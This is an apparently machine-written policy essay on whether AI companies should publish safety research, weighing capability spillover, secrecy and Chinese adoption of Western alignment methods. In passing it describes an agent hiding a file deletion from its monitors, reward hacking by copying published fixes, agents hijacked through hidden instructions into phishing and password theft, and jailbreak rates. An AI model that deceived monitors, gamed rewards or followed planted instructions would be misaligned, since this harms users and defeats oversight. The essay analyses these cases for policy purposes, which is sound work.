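Outsiders could test for hidden mistakes in an analog trained with the honesty method, but it is unclear whether the analog would also reveal the method itself. The proposal requires companies to release training scripts or equivalent documentation, but it also lets them keep proprietary methods secret. A regulator would have to decide which provision applied to the honesty method.

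### A worked example

The costs and benefits of publishing a particular finding can be set out as a short calculation. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a rival that had the honesty method would do 100 units of harm to the United States, after subtracting the benefit of its models becoming more honest. Call this harm *H*. If the company publishes, there is a 90% chance, *p*, that the rival will have the method working while it still matters. The chance is below 100% because the rival might overlook the paper or take too long to reproduce the work. If the company does not publish, the rival can get the method only through a leak, which has a probability of *q*. The cost of publishing is then

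*H* × (*p* − *q*).

Publishing would also have benefits worth 60 units. Of these, 35 would come from outside researchers catching errors in the method, and 25 from developers other than the rival building safer systems.

If the chance of a leak is 10%, publishing adds 100 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 80 units of expected harm, which is more than the benefit, so the company should keep the method secret. If the chance of a leak is 50%, publishing adds only 100 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 40 units, which is less than the benefit, so the company should publish. The method is equally dangerous in both cases, but in the second, secrecy would fail half the time. The company should publish if the chance of a leak is above 30%.

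The company could also publish its test and results without the recipe. Suppose this brings 20 units of benefit, and gives the rival a 10% chance of working out the recipe if it has not already leaked. The net results, compared with keeping everything secret, are:

| | 10% chance of a leak | 50% chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Publish the test and results | 20 − 9 = +11 | 20 − 5 = +15 |
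| Publish everything | 60 − 80 = −20 | 60 − 40 = +20 |

Partial publication is the best choice for a company with good security, but a company with poor security does better to publish everything. So until security improves, anyone who believes, as Aschenbrenner did in 2024, that American companies leak badly has less reason to oppose publication.

The result is just as sensitive to the harm. If the rival's getting the method caused only 50 units of harm, publishing everything would be worthwhile even with a 10% chance of a leak. Real estimates of *H* and *q* depend on how much capability knowledge safety research contains and how well companies keep secrets. People who disagree about these facts can apply the formula correctly and reach opposite answers.

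Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a company might make *q* look larger by arguing that a competitor will soon publish the same finding, so its own paper will make no difference. If every company reasons this way, they will all publish something that each would have preferred to keep secret. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend asking what decision would be best if the whole field adopted it.

They also think researchers should assess a line of research rather than a single paper. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some people objected that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but later models were soon becoming easier to steer. This makes it harder to decide finding by finding, because a series of individually harmless papers could together produce a dangerous method. Reviewers would need to estimate what each finding is likely to lead to, which is much harder than estimating its immediate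 effects.

### Who would assign the tiers

The most serious objection to tiers is that whoever assigns them can abuse them. A company could restrict an embarrassing finding by calling it dangerous. Officials could do the same with a finding that reflected badly on a model the government was using. Such claims would be hard to disprove, because many safety findings contain something a rival could use.

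Navaie proposes a public record of every restriction. A committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer not involved in the study and an outside expert. It would have to state in writing who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access could reduce it, which level of the ladder applied, and when to reconsider. An incomplete answer would be a reason to refuse the restriction. The members would sign a public log showing what kind of material they had withheld. Anyone could appeal to a new committee, at least half of whose members had taken no part in the original decision.

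This would make some abuses easier to spot, since the log might show that a company had restricted most of its unflattering findings and few of its flattering ones. But the lead researcher may want to please an employer, and a company could sometimes use its own safety team instead of the outside expert. Navaie would still require a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces deception, which would cover the honesty method. People would also have to appeal decisions without seeing the material. Navaie admits that rich organisations could produce convincing but hollow paperwork, and nobody has yet tried the scheme.

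Another approach is to put companies at a disadvantage when they keep evidence secret. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors who could not publish their evidence for a safety claim would show it to a confidential panel, which could decide that it was not sensitive enough to withhold. If they could not show it even to the panel, they could still mention the claim, but not use it to argue that a model was safe to release.

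This works when a company wants credit for good news. A company that found that a common training technique teaches models to deceive their monitors might willingly give up the credit to keep the finding secret.

Independent auditors could find problems that a company would rather not disclose. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to see confidential material and publish a summary, while the company's board and sometimes regulators receive the full report. To protect auditors' independence, their proposal would require disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry, and standard contracts that keep companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor.

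The contract also matters when the two sides disagree about what to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses publishing unresolved disagreements alongside the findings. It also describes an exit clause that would let a developer block publication but require disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates. Readers would at least know that an assessment had taken place and could ask why the results were not published.

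A law could combine these ideas by making publication the default, requiring anyone who wants a restriction to justify it, and ending each restriction on a fixed date unless a new committee renews it. The law would also need to make companies record significant safety findings when they make them and give auditors access to the records. Navaie's log begins only when someone asks to restrict a finding, so a company could otherwise avoid it by never writing the finding up.

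## How much capability knowledge safety research contains

How much safety research helps a rival depends heavily on the kind of research. Engineers can apply a training method as soon as they understand the paper, but an account of how a model misbehaved may contain nothing that anyone could use to build a system.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF is the best-documented case. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had learned to continue web pages, so it often failed to do what people asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's answers. To make InstructGPT, the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, then used rankings for another 33,000 prompts to train a reward model.

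People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples to help it follow instructions, so prompting could achieve part of the gain without new training.

This does not mean that RLHF is worth a hundredfold increase in size, because the small model had not acquired the large one's knowledge. The judges compared answers to the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers typed, nearly half of which asked for a piece of writing. On such requests, a model that follows instructions can beat a more knowledgeable one that goes off topic. RLHF made the models worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss researchers call an "alignment tax". Ouyang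 and colleagues recovered much of this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the new training.

Safety and usefulness are hard to separate in these results. On tasks where the answer should have used only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The lower rate made the model more honest, and it is also what paying customers want.

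Paul Christiano, one of Ouyang's co-authors, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guessed that his work there, including some early training of language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, which might have brought powerful AI a few days closer. He thought that training on good written examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once they needed it. Holding it back would also have left people underestimating what the models could do, so progress might have been more sudden when they found out.

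One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. The critic estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Others gave more credit to the free chat window and to improvements in the underlying model. One participant calculated that $10 billion would be 2–5% of a year's investment in AI, broadly defined, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money would speed up advanced AI more than most AI investment does, because more of it would go directly towards that goal.

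They also disagreed about how well a company could have managed without RLHF. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3 on outputs that people rated highly and its successor with RLHF. One participant had seen comparisons that suggested a modest improvement, though the two versions may have differed in other ways. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that the critic considered it commercially unviable. This was evidence of RLHF's value only if Microsoft had trained the chatbot without it, which was a guess.

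Christiano was judging his own work, and all these numbers are rough. But the largest effect in dispute came from a product, ChatGPT, which OpenAI could have released without publishing any papers on RLHF. The investment would probably have followed anyway. Publication made it easier for competitors to build something similar. That effect is smaller than the effect of RLHF as a whole, and nobody in the discussion estimated it separately.

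### Feedback from written principles

RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced some of these labels with about ten principles in plain English.

The team at Anthropic started with a model that RLHF had made helpful, including to people with harmful requests. Training then had two stages:

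1. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer according to a principle picked at random, and rewrote it. It repeated this several times with different principles. Engineers then trained the original model on the final versions.
2. The retrained model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and an AI model chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices took the place of human judgements about harm in training the reward model. The rest of the process was the same as in RLHF.

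People still judged which answers were more helpful, but the method saved a great deal of labour, and engineers could change what they were training for by editing a sentence instead of collecting new labels. The method also made the model more useful. Contractors in earlier work had rewarded evasive answers, so the older model often refused to discuss controversial questions. The new model engaged with them and explained its objections to harmful requests.

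The technique can be used for more than preventing harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later experiment in which an ordinary language model chose between pairs of summaries and pairs of dialogue replies. Models trained on its choices did as well as models trained on human choices. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback and performs about as well or better in early studies. A company with no interest in safety could use the same approach to get better summaries.

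AI feedback also improves as models do. Bai and colleagues tested whether models could pick the better of two responses in 221 existing examples. The models got well over 90% right, so the team wrote 217 harder examples. The judging model must already be good at the task, so a developer with only weak models would gain less from the published method unless it used another company's model as the judge.

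The honesty method resembles these two techniques more than any other safety research.

### Induction heads and the H3 design

Interpretability research produces explanations, which add no capability until developers turn them into something useful. The clearest example began with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a study of how language models pick up patterns from the text they are given.

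Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to look back at earlier words. Suppose a letter mentions "Dr Okafor" and the word "Dr" appears again a page later. One part of the model, called an attention head, has already marked each word with the word before it, so "Okafor" carries a mark for "Dr". A second head, the induction head, finds that mark and copies "Okafor", which the model then predicts as the next word.

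Outside researchers at Redwood Research found the same heads in small transformers. When they replaced an induction head's behaviour with a simple version of this rule, the model kept about 65% of the head's contribution to its accuracy. A version that allowed for slightly longer patterns recovered another 10%.

Attention takes a lot of computation because each word may be compared with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a running memory of the text, so the work grows only slightly faster than the text's length. But in 2022 they were clearly worse at language than transformers.

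Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the research on induction heads to find out why. They gave small models two artificial tasks. In the first, the model had to recall what had followed a special symbol earlier in a sequence, which is what an induction head does. In the second, it had to remember several pairs of symbols and supply the missing half of one pair. The older state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, struggled with both:

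| Correct answers | Random guessing | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head task | 5% | 36% | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Paired symbols | 25% | 86% | 78% | 99.8% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could not reliably recall what followed a cue or compare words in different parts of a text. They built a new design, H3, to do both. One component keeps a short record of recent words so that the model can detect the cue, and a second stores what came next. The model multiplies signals to check whether two words match.

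H3 also did better than the older state space models on ordinary web text. The standard measure is perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. H3 scored 21.0, against 24.0 and 24.9 for the older models and 20.6 for a transformer of similar size. A version with two attention layers added scored 19.6, beating the transformer, and larger hybrids could generate text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

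Interpretability accounts for only part of Fu and colleagues' result. It gave them a good diagnosis, but they borrowed ideas from other efficient designs and took the second task from separate earlier work. They also wrote new software, unrelated to induction heads, that ran state space models faster on existing chips.

### Later influence on model design

The induction head task became a common test for new model designs. *Mamba* (2023) introduced a state space model that its developers trained on sequences of 256 symbols and tested on sequences of up to about a million. They reported that it solved the task perfectly, and called the task surprisingly predictive of how well large language models learn from context. *Geometric SSM* (2025) used the same task and added a harder version in which the cue is several symbols long. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023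 post on LessWrong, the team behind another design, Hyena, wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without research that included the study of induction heads.

A more recent example concerns attention sinks, which are words that often receive a lot of a transformer's attention despite carrying little information. The sink is usually the first word. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) draws on several studies of these sinks and describes a small design change that removes them in models with up to 15 billion parameters. The change may also help models handle longer texts. This is weaker evidence of spillover from safety research, because engineers have their own reasons to study attention sinks. The knowledge may also be hard to reuse, since a fix for one design may fail in another. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the sinks in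 that model to three interacting components, but found that other models develop sinks even when one of the three is missing.

It is unclear how much any of this has contributed to the most capable models. In the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discussion, one commenter knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had reached the best models of 2023. Another replied that interpretability had done just as little for alignment, and that far more papers used it to improve capabilities. Both commenters could be right. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), however, describes H3 as the first state space model to close most of the gap with attention, and H3's software as a direct ancestor of later work.

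*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that interpretability researchers increasingly use what they learn about models' internals to edit models and design new ones. But models designed to be easy to understand usually do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks, so a rival that copied such a design would likely get a weaker model.

### How a test becomes training material

Reinforcement learning needs many tasks and a reliable way to score attempts at them. A good evaluation of a dangerous skill provides both.

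A cyber evaluation could help to train the skill it measures, as RAND warned. For example, British and American testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A developer with a copy of the simulation could let its own model attempt the attack thousands of times and reward it for each step it completed. Most early attempts would fail after a step or two, but when one got further, training would make the model more likely to repeat what had worked. Companies already buy training environments of this general kind, so a published one would save a rival money.

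A list of multiple-choice questions is much less useful for training than a set of tasks with scoring software, because a model can memorise a few hundred answers without learning to do anything new. The questions may still show a developer which subjects to collect more data on. The spillover therefore depends on whether the company publishes the tasks and scoring software or only the results. Evaluators also have reason to keep the tasks private because a high score means little once developers have trained on the test.

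Safety testers' techniques can spill over into capability research, as can their test tasks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for more reliable ways to draw out harmful abilities. Some of these techniques will also draw out harmless abilities, as telling a model to think step by step did.

Research that predicts which abilities will appear as models grow could have a similar effect. It gives people time to prepare safeguards, but it could also help a company decide what to build next. In *Expert Survey* (2025), one respondent worried that the dual-use capabilities this research enables could offset its safety benefits.

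### Research on failures

Some safety research contains little that a developer could use to make a model more capable. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files and tells its monitors that it has not. An incident analysis would describe what the agent did, why the monitors missed it and what the company changed. Other companies could check their monitors for the same weakness, but they would learn almost nothing about training a better agent unless the analysis traced the fault to a particular stage of training and described that stage in detail.

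A safety case also contains limited capability knowledge. It might argue, with test results, that a model is too weak to carry out a certain attack or that monitors would catch an attempt. A rival would learn how capable the model is and perhaps how the company monitors it. Any explanation of how the company trained the model to be safe would be the part most worth withholding.

It is harder to predict how much capability knowledge a study of misbehaviour will contain. A competitor who reads that models flatter their users or hide mistakes learns that a problem exists, but not how to solve it. But some researchers deliberately build models that misbehave in order to study them. Christiano recommended more of this work, including demonstrations of AI agents that cooperate until they have a chance to seize control. A commenter objected that a realistic demonstration would need some of the same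 abilities that would make a future system dangerous, so building one could advance capabilities. In the H3 discussion, someone similarly worried that others could use research into how well models understand their own situation to strengthen that understanding.

These objections apply to a small part of safety research. Most studies of misbehaviour test existing models, and publishing what those models did wrong reveals much less capability knowledge than publishing a fix.

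### What the "Safetywashing" study measured

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They worried that companies could present ordinary improvements as progress on safety.

They first gave each model a capability score based on 12 standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score was the weighted combination of test results that best captured the differences between models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models in the study. They then ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. When there are no ties, this measure, Spearman's correlation, is

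1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, or 100%, and exactly opposite rankings give −100%. Two capability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with each other, so a safety benchmark with a figure that high was behaving like another capability test. Ren and colleagues considered anything below 40% low.

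| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups of people alike | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that bypass safeguards | −31% |
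| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the benchmarks largely measured capability. On others, more capable models did worse because they flattered users more and correctly answered more questions about biological weapons. The study left out interpretability, hidden triggers and other areas without established benchmarks.

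These figures were measured in 2024 on models much weaker than today's. Ren and colleagues recommended rechecking the correlations whenever training methods change.

### Why correlation does not measure spillover

The study compared finished models, most of which differed in size and in the computing power behind them. A larger model stores more facts, so it scores higher on TruthfulQA even if nobody tried to make it truthful. The correlation would be just as high if research on truthfulness had never improved any model's capabilities. The table therefore doesn't show that publishing research on truthfulness gives away a lot of capability, or that publishing research on sycophancy gives away little.

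A benchmark can also track capability across models without tracking it when researchers apply a new method to a single model. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results but also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was about 96%. But researchers can use it to compare two ways of adjusting the same model's confidence, and the one that scores better may add nothing to the model's knowledge.

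A low correlation between a safety benchmark and capability is no more reassuring. Larger models are more sycophantic, but training them not to flatter users might also make them better at finding errors in code. The honesty method could easily improve a benchmark uncorrelated with capability and still help a rival.

Researchers could directly measure how much a safety method adds to a model's capabilities by applying it to one of two identical copies and comparing them on ordinary tasks. Ouyang and colleagues did something close to this when they compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, and found a large gain in usefulness and a small loss on some tests. To estimate the effect of publishing the method, researchers would also need to know how soon other developers would have found it on their own.

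Forecasts about AI safety sometimes assume a value for how much safety research contributes to capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how developers might divide computing power between safety and other uses. Some versions assume that extra safety research also speeds up capabilities, with a spillover setting of 0.2. As an illustration, if an hour of safety research did a fifth as much for capabilities as an hour of capabilities research, and there were ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, safety research would add about 2% to capabilities progress. The average could hide large differences between papers, with most adding nothing and a few adding a great deal.

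### A ranking by type of research

The ratings by Bucknall and colleagues left out training methods and interpretability. The cases above suggest a rough order that includes both:

| Type of research | What a rival could reuse | Likely capability spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods, such as RLHF and Constitutional AI | The recipe | High |
| Evaluations of dangerous skills | Tasks, scoring software and ways to improve performance | Moderate if the company publishes these, low if it publishes only results |
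| Interpretability | Explanations that may suggest a better design | Usually low, occasionally high |
| Studies of misbehaviour | Evidence of a fault and perhaps its cause | Low |
| Safety cases and incident analyses | Facts about one model and its safeguards | Very low, unless they describe the training |

This ranking is based on a few examples and on what each kind of paper normally contains. Interpretability's position is the least certain.

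The ranking also covers only capability. A paper on how to defeat a safeguard may do nothing to improve a rival's models and still be dangerous to publish. But the ranking suggests that the spillover objection is weak against requiring companies to publish incident analyses, safety cases and most studies of misbehaviour. The objection is much stronger for training methods, and a company will often discover a fault and a way to train it out in the same project. If a mandate covered only the fault, the company with the honesty method would have to publish its evidence that models hide their mistakes, but could keep the method secret.

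## What Chinese developers have taken from published Western alignment work

Chinese developers publish detailed reports on how they train their models. These reports show that they have used several Western alignment methods, mostly to make their models better in general and only sometimes to make them safer.

### How DeepSeek used Constitutional AI

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model credits Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper. A program can check the answer to a maths question, but not the quality of a letter of condolence. For tasks that a program cannot check, DeepSeek had V3 judge its own answers, combined several judgements by vote, and used the result as the reward in training.

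Anthropic developed constitutional AI to make models less harmful with fewer human labels. DeepSeek reported that the method greatly improved V3's performance in subjective evaluations, in which judges assess answers to open-ended questions. That part of the report covers general quality, not harmful requests. DeepSeek gave no figure for the method's contribution, so outsiders can't tell how much weaker V3 would have been without it.

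DeepSeek did train its next major model, R1, for safety. In a paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, the company described using two reward models on general questions, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the safety model on about 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Meta had already described using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in its 2023 paper on Llama 2.

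### Qwen, Kimi and GLM

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in 2023, is a simpler alternative to RLHF for teaching models what people prefer. It trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Alibaba used it for Qwen2.5 in 2024, mainly on mathematics, programming, logic and following instructions. The better answer in a pair was often the one that passed an automatic check, such as whether code worked.

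Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a model that judged its own open-ended answers against written criteria. Moonshot hoped this would improve qualities including safety, creativity and factual accuracy. To stop K2 from forgetting useful skills during reinforcement learning, the engineers mixed in other high-quality examples. OpenAI's InstructGPT team had used a similar method, and Moonshot kept part of that method's name, "PTX". Moonshot also trained K2 to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards, using one AI model to generate attacks and another to judge K2's answers.

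In training GLM-4.5, released in mid-2025, Zhipu combined human feedback, AI feedback and automatic checks to improve the model across a wide range of tasks.

| Model | Western method, or a close relative | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Constitutional AI | Better answers to open-ended questions |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety | Both |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | Mathematics, programming, logic and following instructions |
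| Kimi K2 | AI feedback from written criteria | General quality, including safety |
| GLM-4.5 | Human and AI feedback | General quality |

Safety classifiers are the clearest case of Chinese developers reusing Western alignment work for safety alone. These separate models screen users' prompts and the main model's answers. Meta released one called Llama Guard in 2023, and Alibaba released its own, Qwen3Guard, as a public download in 2025. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and covers 119 languages.

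A more recent report, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes something close to the honesty method. It deals with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Some of Xiaomi's programming agents were supposed to fix software bugs but found the published fix and copied it instead. The copied code passed the tests, so training would have rewarded the cheating.

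Xiaomi's engineers turned these cases into training examples in which the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, revises that step and continues within the rules of the task. They found that adding the examples improved the model's alignment. They also screened the training tasks for loopholes and audited the model's behaviour throughout training.

The examples resemble the first stage of Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but the resemblance does not prove that Xiaomi got the idea from Anthropic. Xiaomi also had a commercial reason for the work, because an agent that copies repairs does not learn to make them. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, reports in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that DeepSeek has worked on the same problem.

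### What a citation can and cannot show

DeepSeek's next main report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), shows why citation counts can be a misleading measure of what a developer has borrowed. It describes RLHF as the traditional method for tasks that are hard to check, but says DeepSeek has stopped using the conventional kind of reward model. V4 instead grades its own answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to answer well and to grade well simultaneously. DeepSeek says this takes only a small amount of human labelling.

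This is still fairly close to Constitutional AI, which DeepSeek had credited 16 months earlier. But the V4 report does not cite the papers that introduced Constitutional AI, InstructGPT or DPO. Someone who looked only at the reference list would conclude that V4 did not draw on any Western alignment research. Papers often stop citing the source of a method once it becomes common knowledge.

A citation can also overstate how much a developer took from the cited work. To build V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then combined them using a technique called on-policy distillation. In this technique, the final model generates an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each word closer to those of a specialist. The specialists were all DeepSeek's own models, so this is different from copying an American one.

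*DeepSeek-V4* credits two sources for the technique. One is an October 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, published about six months before DeepSeek released V4. That post built on Alibaba's report on Qwen3, which had described the technique in May 2025, so V4 is not a clear case of rapid Chinese use of an American publication. The other source is a 2024 paper by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

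A citation shows the engineers knew about a paper. If they also describe using its method, they probably did. Neither fact shows they needed the paper, since they might have found the method themselves or learned it from open-source code or a new colleague. By late 2024, for example, many developers were using AI models to grade other models' answers, and DeepSeek might well have tried this for V3 even if Anthropic had published nothing.

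Technical reports also omit some sources of progress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and developers are unlikely to cite such extraction. The reports are therefore good evidence of which published methods Chinese developers found useful, but poor evidence of how far behind those developers would be without those methods.

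### GRPO and the flow back to the United States

DeepSeek's best-known contribution to AI training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it published in February 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO simplifies PPO, a reinforcement learning method that OpenAI published in 2017 and later used to train InstructGPT.

PPO needs to know whether an answer was better or worse than expected. It normally trains a second model, often as large as the first, to supply the expectation. GRPO does without this second model. The model being trained writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is

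(*r* − *m*) / *s*,

where *r* is the answer's score, *m* is the group's average score and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and two are right. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

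Dropping the second model saves a lot of memory, which matters to a company short of chips. In the original paper, GRPO raised a small model's score on a standard set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek later used GRPO to train R1 and was still using it for V4.

American developers adopted GRPO. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, switched one of its open models from PPO to GRPO in early 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia used GRPO for reasoning models built on Meta's Llama. OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little about their training to show whether they gained anything from it.

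Other Chinese work has reached American developers. The chipmaker AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) cites the reports on DeepSeek's V2, V3 and V4. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from an American start-up, cites two of Moonshot's papers. Like the citations in Chinese papers, these do not show that the developers depended on the work cited.

Some ideas have moved in both directions between Western and Chinese developers. American researcher Keller Jordan and his colleagues introduced the Muon training algorithm in 2024. Moonshot showed in 2025 how to use it on large models, and DeepSeek cites both pieces of work in explaining how it trained V4.

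Muon and GRPO are capability research, so this exchange provides little direct evidence about safety findings. But it affects the argument about the American lead. If American companies published more and Chinese companies went on publishing, each side would learn from the other, and the net loss to the United States would be smaller than one would estimate by counting only the American ideas in Chinese models.

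### Security tests of DeepSeek's models

Supporters of wide publication hope that Chinese developers will use alignment research to make their models safer. In September 2025 CAISI published relevant tests comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The tests used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

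One set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails or web pages an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' passwords.

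The figure of 12 is a ratio, so it would be the same whether the rates were 60% and 5% or 12% and 1%, which are very different levels of danger. The jailbreak rates that *Foreign Affairs* cited from the same tests, 94% for R1-0528 and 8% for the American models, are easier to interpret.

CAISI had a stake in the result, because part of its job is to support American leadership in AI. The commerce secretary used the announcement to declare that American AI "dominates". But gaps this large are unlikely to come from bias alone, and researchers outside government have found similar weaknesses in a later model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro failed almost completely under attack.

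DeepSeek had given R1 safety training of a kind already published, but the updated model still did badly. Knowing a method is evidently not enough, because the results also depend on how many kinds of attack the training covers and how much helpfulness the developer will give up to resist them.

When CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, it published results on capability and cost but none on hijacking or jailbreaks. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4*, includes evaluations in subjects such as mathematics, programming, Chinese writing and office work, but no safety benchmarks.

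Chinese authorities do take the hijacking of AI agents seriously. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned in March 2026 about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. One danger it named was hidden instructions on web pages that make the agent leak data.

### Research and testing in China

China has many AI safety researchers. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety, on subjects such as misuse in biology and chemistry and how to test models for power-seeking. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) put the monthly figure at about 36 by June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, almost four times as many as about two years earlier.

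Most of the research groups, however, are at universities, while companies train the models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. Regulators focus on the content models produce.

Chinese companies also publish few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match only 31 of them to a published safety result, and only nine had one by the day of release. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

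The companies may have tested more models than this in private. The count also starts in 2021, before most developers anywhere published such tests. Even so, Chinese companies appear to have adopted Western training methods much more readily than the practice of reporting safety results.

Chinese institutions outside the companies do some testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a major state-affiliated think tank, found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The academy acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. It has also invited companies to register their models for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*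 (2026).

Concordia AI runs its own tests of leading models, including some from outside China. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold. The models were becoming more capable of causing harm, so risk could rise even as safeguards improved.

Company practice may now be changing. In autumn 2026 the same newsletter covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, limits on Kimi's use for cyberattacks and a new safety department at ByteDance. OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, but Chinese companies may have adopted these measures because their models had become more dangerous, regardless of what Western developers had published.

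### Safety frameworks and promises

Chinese developers seem to have adopted Western policy documents more readily than Western safety practice. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that Chinese companies were making safety commitments similar to Western ones. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, also judged that the Chinese commitments largely mirrored those made elsewhere.

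In 2024 Zhipu joined Western developers in promising to publish a framework for managing severe risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework of this kind that any developer could use, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But adopting a framework takes much less work than adopting a safeguard, and a company can sign a promise without changing how it trains or tests a model.

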